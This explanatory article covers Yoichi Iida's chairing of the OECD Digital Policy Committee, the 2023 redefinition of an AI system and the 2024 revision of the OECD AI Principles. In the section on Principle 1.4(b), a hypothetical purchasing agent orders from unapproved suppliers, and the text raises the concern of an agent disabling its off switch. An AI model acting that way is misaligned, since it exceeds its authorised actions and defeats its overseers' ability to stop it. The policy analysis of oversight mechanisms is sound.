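# Yoichi Iida as Chair of the OECD Digital Policy Committee and the 2024 Update of the OECD AI Principles

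## Yoichi Iida and the committee behind the OECD's AI work

Yoichi Iida is a Japanese government official who in January 2020 became chair of the committee that prepares digital policy standards at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The committee, now called the Digital Policy Committee, consists of government delegates. It is responsible for the OECD's ten principles on artificial intelligence (AI), which date from May 2019. While Iida was chair, the committee proposed a new definition of an AI system in 2023 and a broader revision of the AI Principles in 2024. In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments whose Steering Committee Iida has co-chaired.

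Iida's home ministry is the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which handles telecommunications. A different Yoichi Iida, who made his career in the trade ministry, became Japan's National Cyber Director in July 2025.

### The Recommendation and its Adherents

The Principles form the core of a legal instrument, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A Recommendation is a political commitment, and the OECD expects the governments that join it to do their best to carry it out. It is not legally binding, unlike an OECD Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it.

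Those governments, called Adherents, include all 38 OECD members. Other countries may also join, and eight had done so by December 2023, according to the OECD's (2024) report to its Council: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts it among ten non-member Adherents.

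Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told Japan SPOTLIGHT in March 2024 that the organisation has no formal means of enforcing such a text. It relies on peer review and on publishing what countries do. OECD wording can later become enforceable when a legislature copies it into law, as the European Union did with the definition of an AI system in its AI Act.

Five of the Principles concern values and apply to all "AI actors", meaning organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. The other five are policy recommendations for governments. The table gives the headings from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019); the 2024 revision changed several of them.

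| Principle, 2019 heading | Main request |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as capacity for human determination |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors should make people aware when they interact with AI, and let those it harms challenge the outcome |
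| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse; AI actors should ensure traceability and manage risks |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems |
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Governments should consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Governments should foster infrastructure and ways to share data and AI knowledge |
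| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Governments should consider controlled testing and adapt their regulation |
| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Governments should equip people with skills and support displaced workers |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Governments should work together on the Principles, technical standards and indicators |

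### How a text reaches the Council

In May 2018 the committee, then called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, agreed to set up an expert group for what became the 2019 text. The group had more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019: twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. The Council adopted it on 22 May. According to the OECD, the Council consists of the members' ambassadors and the European Commission, is chaired by the Secretary-General and decides by consensus.

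The OECD's published list of participants names Wonki Min, a vice-minister at South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, not Iida, as chair of both the expert group and the committee during the drafting of the 2019 Principles. Japan's members in the group were two professors, Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano. The OECD also thanked Kentaro Kotsuki, an official from Iida's ministry, for his contributions. Iida's name does not appear, and it is a mistake to credit him with drafting the Principles.

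Since 2022, drafts on AI have gone through the Working Party on AI Governance before reaching the committee and then the Council. The Working Party shares the abbreviation AIGO with the 2018–2019 expert group, which makes OECD documents easy to misread. The expert group was informal, and its members included company and trade union staff. The Working Party is a standing subgroup of the committee, made up of government delegates, and outside experts now advise through a separate network. Approval by the committee and the Council can be quick. The committee and the Working Party met jointly on 16 October 2023 to approve the new definition of an AI system, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

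### What a chair can and cannot do

Iida gave the fullest account of the chair's job in an interview for the Polish foreign ministry's *Inside the OECD* (2022), a book in which committee chairs answer the same questions. He said that he and the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, circulate documents as early as they can so that governments have time to settle their positions. When the comments come in, they look for the best way to reach consensus and take the options to the Bureau, the committee's steering group. The Bureau's reactions shape the proposal that goes to the full committee. Meanwhile, Iida and the Secretariat talk to the countries that have raised concerns and try to persuade them before the meeting.

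A chair who works this way has some say over timing and over which compromise the members consider. The committee and the Council both decide by consensus, so he cannot adopt a text on his own authority or override a member that firmly opposes it. The Secretariat supplies the policy analysis and brings the countries' views together. Iida also advised future chairs to stay neutral and set aside their own government's position.

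This is a chair's account of his own work, in a book meant to show the committees at their best, and it contains no example of a dispute he settled. But it does explain why his influence is hard to trace. Most of what he describes happens in conversations before a meeting, and the Recommendation records only that the Council acted "on the proposal of the Digital Policy Committee".

### Iida's career

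Iida earned an economics degree from the University of Tokyo and in 1988 joined the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, which later became part of his present ministry. According to a conference biography, Informa's *Yoichi Iida* (2025), he was seconded to the OECD Secretariat's division for information, computer and communications policy from 1991 to 1993. He served at the Japanese embassy in Germany from 1998 to 2001. In the 2022 interview, he said his time in the Secretariat had made him dream of returning as a national delegate, and he called the role of chair a "dream come true".

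Iida came to AI through two Japanese presidencies. In 2016, when Japan led the G7, he chaired the working group for the meeting of information and communications technology ministers. According to GPAI's *Yoichi Iida*, another official biography, that group proposed an international discussion of AI principles. Sheehan partly supports this account. He said that the OECD's own AI work began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan", though he was speaking about the country as a whole, and to a Japanese magazine.

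In 2019 Japan led the G20, and Iida chaired its Digital Economy Task Force. The task force endorsed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from the OECD's Recommendation, and G20 leaders welcomed them at their Osaka summit that June. Iida had no recorded part in the expert group behind the 2019 OECD Principles, but he chaired the talks that brought its results to large countries outside the OECD, including China and India.

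The committee elected him on 21 November 2019, the first day of its 80th session. His ministry, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, announced the result the next day in *Yoichi Iida, Director of International Research and Policy Coordination* (2019) and described him as chair for 2020. The committee must have kept him on, because he introduced himself as its chair at a public session in June 2025 and gave the title again on the cover of his slides for a study meeting in November 2025. It is uncertain whether he has held the post throughout 2026.

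The committee changed its name from the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) to the Digital Policy Committee during those years, but the exact date is unclear. An OECD report from 2023 still has the abbreviation CDEP in its document number, while the report to the Council of 24 April 2024 uses the new name and explains the old one in a footnote, so the change probably happened between the two. Iida's slides from June 2024 still list him as chair of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy.

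### His priorities for the committee

In 2022, Iida named three priorities for the committee. He wanted it to keep its lead and expertise in the core issues of digital policy, such as privacy, digital security and communication networks. He also wanted to work with the chairs of other OECD committees so that they knew about each other's digital work and could coordinate it. Finally, he wanted the committee's products and standards to stay relevant and useful to policymakers.

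None of the three mentions AI. The last comes closest to what followed, since the OECD later said it revised the Principles to keep them relevant. That is weak evidence of foresight, because a review was due whoever held the chair. In 2019 the Council had told the committee to report within five years on whether the Recommendation was still relevant.

Elsewhere in the interview, he said that OECD members differ in important ways on digital policy, although they are considered like-minded. He expected consensus to become harder to reach, above all on cross-border data flows. He thought that closer monitoring of how countries implement OECD standards could be useful, but that the committee had to choose where to use its limited resources. He singled out the link between digital technology and climate policy as an area to strengthen.

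### The committee's AI work from 2020 to 2023

In Iida's first years, much of the committee's AI work was finding out what governments were doing with the Principles. In February 2020 the OECD launched the AI Policy Observatory, a public website with a database of national AI policies. Twice a year, contact points in each participating government fill in a survey on new initiatives, their budgets and their target groups. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from Adherents and the European Union. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 of the 46 Adherents had one by early 2024. These figures rely on governments' own reports. Many of the strategies might have appeared without the OECD, although Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told it that theirs draw on the Principles.

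The Network of Experts, also dating from February 2020, is an informal group that advises the OECD on AI. Iida said in 2022 that it had over 300 people in three working groups, and Sheehan said in March 2024 that it had more than 400. The group advises the committee and warns it early of technical developments that delegates might otherwise miss.

According to the OECD's timeline, two reports followed in June 2021. One reviewed how Adherents were designing and governing their AI policies, with examples for each of the five recommendations to governments. The other presented a framework for comparing tools that help make AI systems trustworthy. A second implementation report (OECD, 2023) covered initiatives that countries had reported by May 2023. It updated the account of national strategies and added a comparison of regulatory approaches, from ethics frameworks to AI-specific laws.

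The OECD's Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, published in February 2022, helps users distinguish between kinds of AI, such as systems that read medical images and systems that generate text, and assess the risks of each. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used it in its AI Risk Management Framework. The committee created the Working Party on AI Governance in March 2022. In December 2022, the OECD's digital ministers met in Gran Canaria, where AI and emerging technologies made up one of four themes, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI.

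The AI Incidents Monitor launched at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2023. It uses AI and other tools to search reliable news sources for cases in which AI has caused harm or concern, such as deepfakes, disinformation or safety failures. The results give a picture of the frequency, type and location of these cases, but they omit any that the press does not report.

It is unclear how much of this work should be credited to the committee. Sheehan described the data, tools and expert network as a complement to the OECD's usual committees and working parties, but the committee did approve the two implementation reports. Iida listed the 2021 reports and the classification framework among the committee's key outputs, and he praised the quality of the Secretariat's work. None of these sources credits him with designing a particular product.

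### The Hiroshima AI Process

Iida had a more direct role in the G7. In 2023, when Japan again held the presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in response to ChatGPT and similar systems, and Iida chaired its working group. By the end of the year the G7 had agreed on voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD helped to build the evidence base and later reused questions from its G7 survey when it asked Adherents about the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Iida was therefore chairing the G7 group on behalf of the Japanese presidency while also chairing an OECD committee in which he was supposed to be neutral.

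Companies can report how they follow the code by answering a seven-section questionnaire on an OECD website. Iida (2025), in *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況* ("The state of governance discussions in the digital field, including AI"), listed 20 submissions, including those from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school in Korea. According to the same slides, a University of Tokyo research group heard from 11 of the companies. Some found it hard to persuade their management that a report was worthwhile, because few people had heard of the process, and some feared that outsiders would use the answers to rank them.

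At the OECD's ministerial meeting in May 2024, Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida also launched a Friends Group for governments that support the process. Iida chairs the group, which included 58 countries and regions by October 2025.

### His views on international AI governance

In his recent talks, Iida has consistently said that Japan began the international discussion in 2016, the OECD Principles gave it a foundation, and the Hiroshima process dealt with the new risks of generative AI. Iida (2024) laid out this history in the slides for *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* and presented non-binding frameworks alongside the European Union's regulation. Much of the deck states the Japanese government's position and summarizes Kishida's message to the OECD. The speaker's notes for one slide, on the Principles, refer to "Yoichi" in the third person, so they were evidently written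 for somebody else.

Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025) includes a transcript of a session that Iida moderated at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting. He said that the Principles had "paved a robust foundation for national and international AI governance" and that Japan's new AI law, then a month old, reflected them in many places. The machine-made summary above the transcript needs to be read with more care. According to the summary, all participants agreed on the need to move from principles to practice, but in the opening exchanges Lucia Russo, an OECD economist, made that argument, while Iida mostly recounted history and asked questions. Both the summary and the transcript call him a former "Assistant Prime Minister", but his title in 2024 was Assistant Vice Minister.

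The slides of November 2025 are again written largely from the government's perspective. They recommend working out how Japan's guidelines for business and the Hiroshima code correspond to the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so that companies can use them together. They also report that the United States and others opposed a joint declaration at the G20 digital ministers' meeting in South Africa in September 2025, and the host issued a chair's statement instead. This was an example of the trouble Iida had predicted in 2022, though it occurred in the G20 rather than the OECD.

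## How the OECD redefined an AI system in 2023

The OECD's current definition of an AI system dates from 8 November 2023. The OECD Council kept it unchanged when it revised the AI Principles in May 2024. Because the text now in force contains both sets of changes, the definition is easily mistaken for part of the 2024 revision. A bracketed note in *AI Systems*, part of a handbook from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, distinguishes the two amendments.

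Member countries chose to change the definition before they had finished the five-year report on the Recommendation. In a post explaining the update, the OECD said the definition had to stay technically accurate as generative AI developed. It also had a strategic reason, because the European Union and Japan were working on their own policies. If they used the OECD's wording, the same definition would apply across jurisdictions, and the OECD would strengthen its position in international AI governance.

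### From the Working Party to the memorandum

The Working Party on AI Governance discussed the definition at sessions from November 2022 until its joint meeting with the committee in October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the discussions probably began before anyone knew how widely people would use it.

The committee approved a longer explanation of the definition on 15 December 2023. The OECD published it on 5 March 2024 as the *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* and summarized its main points in a second post, *What is AI?*.

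Neither post mentions Iida, and no source credits him with any of the wording. Outside experts contributed some of the published reasoning. The Living Library, which reposted the 2023 explanation, names the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an author.

### What changed in the wording

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
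| Input and inference | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Environment | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy and adaptiveness | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

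The OECD dropped "human-defined" because developers do not write every objective into a system. A language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of the model's answers. A self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules has the implicit objective of protecting lives. Some recommender systems learn more about their objectives from their users while running.

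According to the memorandum, a system's objectives always trace back to a human who started its development, even though some systems develop sub-objectives of their own. Without this explanation, the deletion could suggest that machines now choose their own purposes.

The definition now includes input because a system depends on it both before and after release. Input includes training data and the rules and code that people write, and later a user's prompt or search query. "Infers" usually refers to the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output, as when an image recogniser passes the pixels of a picture through a neural network and names the object in it. The memorandum also applies the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" to the building phase, when developers derive a model from data.

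The OECD added "content" to make clear that the Recommendation applies to systems that generate text, images or video. It regards content as technically a subset of the three older kinds of output, so it meant the addition to clarify the definition's scope, not to widen it. The even smaller change from "real" to "physical" brought the text into line with other international documents. It also removed the suggestion that virtual environments are not real, since a system can act in them and receive input from them.

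The last change separates autonomy from adaptiveness. Autonomy is the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement once people have delegated a task to it. Adaptiveness is a system's ability to keep changing after its initial development, as when speech recognition adjusts to one person's voice. The OECD also feared that readers would think "operate with varying levels" described a single system whose autonomy rises and falls, rather than differences between systems.

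Adaptiveness matters to regulators because if a system keeps learning, a safety check at release may no longer hold a year later. According to the memorandum, the developer would need assurance about every future version with any data it might receive, which is much harder than checking a fixed system. Automated tests during each round of adaptation can reduce the problem.

### Three test cases

A chatbot built on a language model easily fits the definition. Its developers trained it to predict the next word in large amounts of text, so many of its objectives are implicit. The user's prompt is the input, and the reply is content. Because developers derived the model from data, the chatbot meets the wider meaning of "infers" as well as the usual one. It fits whether or not it keeps learning after release, because systems can vary in adaptiveness under the definition.

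A **spam filter that learns** from labelled emails also fits the definition. The memorandum lists simple classifiers among the systems with explicit objectives, and the filter sorts messages into two classes. Its output is a prediction that a message is spam, or a decision to move it to another folder. The filter may be very simple, but the OECD deliberately included such systems. They can still carry risks, although their safety may be easier to show.

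A program that applies only fixed rules written by people, such as one that blocks every email from a list of addresses, is harder to classify. Nobody trained it and it derives no model from data, which counts against calling it an AI system. But the memorandum treats human-written rules as a form of input and accepts models that people develop by hand. It also includes symbolic AI, in which experts write down their knowledge and the program reasons from it. A rule can imply an objective, as with a driving system's rule that it must stop at a red light.

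The most plausible dividing line is how much reasoning the program does. Engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game, but it found good moves by working out how the game might continue. A program that looks up an address does nothing comparable, so it probably falls outside the definition. But the OECD sets no minimum amount of reasoning, so a program that calculates tax or checks whether somebody qualifies for a benefit may or may not count as an AI system.

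The OECD accepts this uncertainty, describing "no clear red line but a continuum of features" in *What is AI?*. Public opinion does not resolve it either, since many people no longer think of software that reads printed text as AI, even though it uses textbook AI methods.

### Is the definition too broad?

Nearly every program takes an input and produces an output, so a loose reading of "infers" would count most software as AI. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had drawn a similar complaint. It listed the techniques that counted as AI, and according to *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), the list covered almost all existing and future software. The OECD's definition has no list of techniques, so its scope depends far more on how "infers" is read.

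Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that successive OECD texts made the boundary between a model and a system less clear. The boundary matters where a law gives one set of duties to the company that makes a model and another to the company that builds a product around it. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's work. The memorandum calls a model "a core component of an AI system" and acknowledges that other interpretations exist. For current neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose a more concrete distinction, in which the model is the trained parameters and architecture, and the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

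The definition is inclusive on purpose, according to the memorandum's response to the criticism that it is too broad. Governments may need to add criteria to narrow it for a particular use, and it does not determine who is liable for harm or what a country should regulate. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?* similarly defended broad wording, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has been a vague term for decades and that a definition that settled its meaning would not match how people use it.

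This is a good answer for a non-binding Recommendation, but a weaker one once a legislature copies the wording into law, because a company then needs to know whether the law covers its product.

### The definition in European law

The definition closest to the OECD's is in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted in May 2024. As quoted in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the definition refers to outputs that "may influence" environments, while the OECD's uses "can influence". In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) said the drafters had used the revised OECD definition for its quality and to harmonise terms between countries. The report contrasts AI with simpler software that runs only on rules defined by people. Countries that join may specify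 the definition further in their own law, but may not limit its scope.

The EU's AI Act uses the same core phrases in a different order. It moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence, defining an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that may keep adapting once it is in use. The OECD had just dropped that quoted phrase, which dated from its 2019 definition, because it could be misread. Influence ran both ways, since the Commission's 2021 draft already included "content" among the outputs, two years before the OECD added it.

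The definition began to apply in the EU on 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved draft guidelines on it four days later and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some autonomy as necessary and adaptiveness as optional. They cite the OECD memorandum when they divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and like the memorandum, they apply "infers how" to the building phase. Recital 12 of the Act, an explanatory passage in its preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which the OECD's definition does not explicitly do. This makes it clearer in the EU that the fixed-rule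 program is not an AI system. The Commission and the OECD also differ on chess programs.

| Program | OECD's explanation | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot built on a language model | AI system | AI system |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | AI system | AI system |
| Program that filters data by fixed criteria | Unclear, probably not | Not an AI system |
| Chess program that searches possible moves | AI system (Deep Blue) | Not an AI system if it uses minimax search and fixed evaluation rules |

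The Commission still includes logic-based systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis that drew conclusions from doctors' encoded knowledge. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the Act covers an automated reasoner that works out how to decide asylum claims, even if it has learned nothing from data, but not a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form a computer can run, however complex it is.

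Statistical methods are harder to classify. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". According to the guidelines, these models have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under Recital 12, however, the capacity to infer is itself what goes beyond basic data processing. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to another passage of the guidelines, in which the Commission excludes some machine learning merely because of its performance.

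Lenders have reason to care, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and many of their scorecards rely on logistic regression. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, sorts systems into five levels according to how far data shape the path from input to output:

- **Level 0:** people fix everything in advance.
- **Level 1:** data set the numbers in a formula that people chose, as in ordinary regression.
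- **Level 2:** data select among structures that people specified.
- **Level 3:** data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
- **Level 4:** data also shape how the system represents its input, as in a large language model.

Level 3 and above clearly count as inference under the Act, but the guidelines can be read two ways on level 1. For example, the Commission names a trained spam filter as an AI system, yet a developer could build one with logistic regression, which is not AI on one of those readings.

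The breadth of the definition is less of a problem than it might be, because a system that meets it does not automatically face requirements under the Act. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face none. The uncertainty matters most in fields such as credit, where meeting the definition may subject a borderline system to strict duties it would otherwise avoid.

### AI agents

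The OECD has since examined how AI agents fit the definition, without proposing to change it. In the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published in February 2026, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto compared existing definitions of agents with the elements of the 2023 text. PPC Land's trade-press summary, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, reports that all 18 sources they reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input.

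The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* separates two terms that companies often use interchangeably. AI agents are systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools where needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and pursue it over a longer period with little supervision. The paper also ranks autonomy in four steps: systems that only recommend an action, systems that wait for approval before acting, systems that act unless a person stops them, and systems that act entirely on their own.

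*Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, including the OECD Recommendation, and argues that they fail to deal adequately with agentic systems. The criticism is partly fair. An agent that books travel or spends an advertising budget meets the 2023 definition because it has objectives, infers from input and produces decisions that affect its environment. But a chatbot that only answers questions also meets it, and regulators cannot use the sentence on varying autonomy to distinguish the two. The four steps would help, but they appear in a working paper and are not part of the Recommendation. The OECD's next study, *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), used interviews to examine how organisations develop, deploy and govern these systems.

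## What the May 2024 revision changed in the AI Principles

The OECD Council adopted the revised AI Principles on 3 May 2024, at the end of a two-day ministerial meeting in Paris. The revision kept all ten Principles and much of their wording. The main additions concern misinformation, misuse, ways to stop a system that behaves in undesired ways, and the duties that companies share along the AI supply chain. The rise of generative AI prompted many of these additions, although the revised Principles do not use the term.

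### From review to adoption

The revision came out of the five-year review that the Council ordered in 2019, but well before the OECD finished its report on that review, it already expected to make changes. The Japan News' *OECD set to revise principles on AI in 2024* (2023) reports that on 30 October 2023, Deputy Secretary-General Yoshiki Takeuchi said he expected a revision by the end of 2024. He mentioned transparency and misinformation, and the new text covers both.

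In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to delegates of the Working Party on AI Governance, with some questions taken from its earlier G7 survey. The committee approved the revised text on 4 April 2024, according to *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2024). The EU was itself preparing to join the Recommendation, and its member states' delegates raised no reservations when they examined the text on 23 April.

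The report to the OECD Council followed on 24 April. In it, the OECD concluded that the Recommendation was still "fit for purpose overall" but that there was "an opportunity to update" it. The OECD's later background note goes further and describes the updates as needed. The same committee prepared both the report and the revision, so the report gives the drafters' own justification for their changes.

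Japan chaired the ministerial meeting for the first time in ten years, on the 60th anniversary of its OECD membership. Its internal affairs minister, Matsumoto, led the session on AI, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024). The Recommendation now had 47 Adherents, including the EU.

The table compares the five values-based Principles in the 2019 text with those in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The reasons for the changes come from the report to the Council.

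| Principle | 2019 | 2024 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | Protect natural environments | Also names "environmental sustainability" as a goal | Its importance had grown over five years |
| 1.2 Rights and values | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | "Human agency and oversight", including against misuse; action on misinformation | Realistic synthetic content; people use systems in ways their makers did not intend |
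| 1.3 Transparency | Plain information to help people challenge an outcome | Plain information, "where feasible and useful", to help people understand an output | AI actors needed a clearer account of what to disclose |
| 1.4 Robustness and safety | Included traceability and risk management | Adds ways to override, repair or decommission systems, and to support information integrity | Debate about loss of human control; harm to democratic processes |
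| 1.5 Accountability | One general sentence | Takes over traceability and risk management; adds responsible business conduct | Both apply to every Principle and every phase of a system's life |

### Oversight and disclosure

The new heading of Principle 1.2 lists the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy. Privacy was already in the text, but the OECD wanted to make it more prominent because governments ranked it among the main risks of generative AI.

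The change from "human determination" to "human agency and oversight" matters more in practice. "Determination" suggests a person making or confirming a decision, while "oversight" also covers watching a system as it runs. The safeguards now extend to three kinds of risk: use outside a system's purpose, such as an employer using a transcription tool to rate its staff's moods; deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a coding assistant to prepare a cyber-attack; and accidental misuse, such as a careless operator giving a medical system data in the wrong units. The 2019 text mentioned "foreseeable use or misuse" only under robustness, as a condition that a system should withstand.

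Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should now explain a system's capabilities and limitations. The Council also changed who should receive plain information about a result, and for what purpose. Under the 2019 text, for example, a job applicant whom a program ranked near the bottom was to receive plain information about the factors and logic behind the ranking in order to challenge it. Since 2024, everyone the system affects should receive plain information in order to understand the output, and this can include the sources of the data. A separate item covers information for challenging the output but does not require it to be plain.

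The revision should therefore give more people more information about how a system reached its result. The new condition "where feasible and useful" is a weakness, because the developer of a large neural network could argue that it cannot trace the logic behind one ranking. The applicant would then have less to rely on than under the old wording.

The Council also replaced "outcome" with "output", a change not explained in the report. In the hiring example, the output is the ranking and the outcome is the rejection, so a strict reader could say the applicant may now challenge only the ranking. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, describe both changes in reverse. They say that "output" became "outcome", and that plain information was previously meant for understanding a result and is now meant for challenging it.

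### Misinformation and free expression

The revision deals with false content in two places. Under Principle 1.2, respect for human rights and democratic values includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". Under Principle 1.4, mechanisms should "bolster information integrity" where technically feasible. The OECD described information integrity in terms of people's ability to get accurate, evidence-based and varied information. It worried that convincing synthetic content could distort public debate and markets, incite violence and damage democratic processes.

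The clause in 1.2 protects freedom of expression and other rights under applicable international law, and the clause in 1.4 requires "respect for freedom of expression". The OECD regards free expression and access to reliable information as compatible aims. In its view, freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information, so people who cannot find reliable sources have lost part of that freedom.

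That argument works well for some measures. A label showing that a video is synthetic informs viewers without removing any content. At the ministerial meeting, Prime Minister Kishida promised support for technology that verifies who originated content, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Such technology can show where a video came from but not whether its message is true. It would also create a new problem for speech if it forced anonymous writers to identify themselves.

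The argument is weaker when a company blocks content or a chatbot refuses to discuss a disputed subject. Somebody has to decide what is false, and the Recommendation defines neither misinformation nor disinformation. It also has no test for when a restriction goes too far, such as whether a milder measure would have worked. A government that wanted to suppress criticism could cite the duty to address misinformation and ignore the protections that accompany it. Critics could cite those protections in reply, but they could not enforce them in court because the Recommendation is non-binding.

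### Stopping a system that misbehaves

The revision added Principle 1.4(b), which calls for mechanisms to ensure that AI systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD linked the idea to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held in November 2023.

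A developer might sell a chain of shops a purchasing agent that has access to the chain's accounts and a target for keeping shelves full. If the agent begins to order from suppliers that nobody has approved, the clause applies even if the goods turn out to be fine, because undesired behaviour is enough to trigger it, even without harm.

To override the agent, somebody must be able to cancel its pending orders and block new ones. A repair might mean narrowing its permissions, rewriting its instructions or retraining the model, and a sensible developer would test the result before switching the agent back on. If no repair works, the developer and the shops must retire the agent safely by stopping every running copy, withdrawing its access to the accounts and handing its open orders to staff, since shutting off a system in the middle of its work can cause damage too.

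Before an incident, the developer would have to build the controls into the product and agree with the shops on who may use them, because the developer controls the software and the shops control the accounts. Principle 1.5 also covers traceability, which here means keeping records that show why the agent chose those suppliers. Its new wording on co-operation applies to the developer, the shops and any company that supplied the model.

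The clause "mechanisms should be in place" does not name who is responsible, whereas the duties on traceability and risk management fall explicitly on AI actors. Elsewhere the Recommendation calls on all AI actors to apply the Principles "according to their respective roles", so the developer and the shops would share responsibility, but each could claim that the other should act.

The revised Principles call for mechanisms to override or decommission AI systems only "as appropriate". Some flexibility makes sense, since a spam filter hardly needs an emergency procedure. But the Council set no criteria for deciding which systems do need one, such as how much autonomy they have or how much money they can spend. It also did not say how fast an override must work or whether anybody must test it. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, and it could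 argue that decommissioning is not appropriate in its case.

Official summaries make the clause sound firmer than it is. In its press release, the OECD (2024) promised "robust mechanisms and safeguards" and left out the qualification. According to the OECD's background note, systems can be shut down "by human interaction", but 1.4(b) does not include those words. An automatic cut-off would therefore satisfy the clause, and may be better for an agent that places hundreds of orders a minute. Human oversight remains a separate expectation under 1.2.

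The OECD has also been inconsistent about the clause's purpose. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the update, says the Principles address tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with the report's reference to loss of control. The purchasing agent shows that the clause is useful without any such scenario. The clause is less adequate for the danger the report raised, a system that people try to stop and cannot. Read strictly, "ensure" rules out an off switch that the agent can disable, but the Recommendation gives no method for determining whether an agent could disable a switch.

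### Accountability and the smaller changes

The OECD moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle because its later work had shown that they apply to all the values-based Principles. For instance, a company should keep records to detect discrimination as well as to prevent accidents.

The move alone can change how a country's laws compare with others. Giardini and Fritz match regulatory requirements from around the world to the Principles. When they updated this matching for the new text, the share of requirements under accountability rose to 32%, with the largest increases in Canada and the United States, though the laws had not changed.

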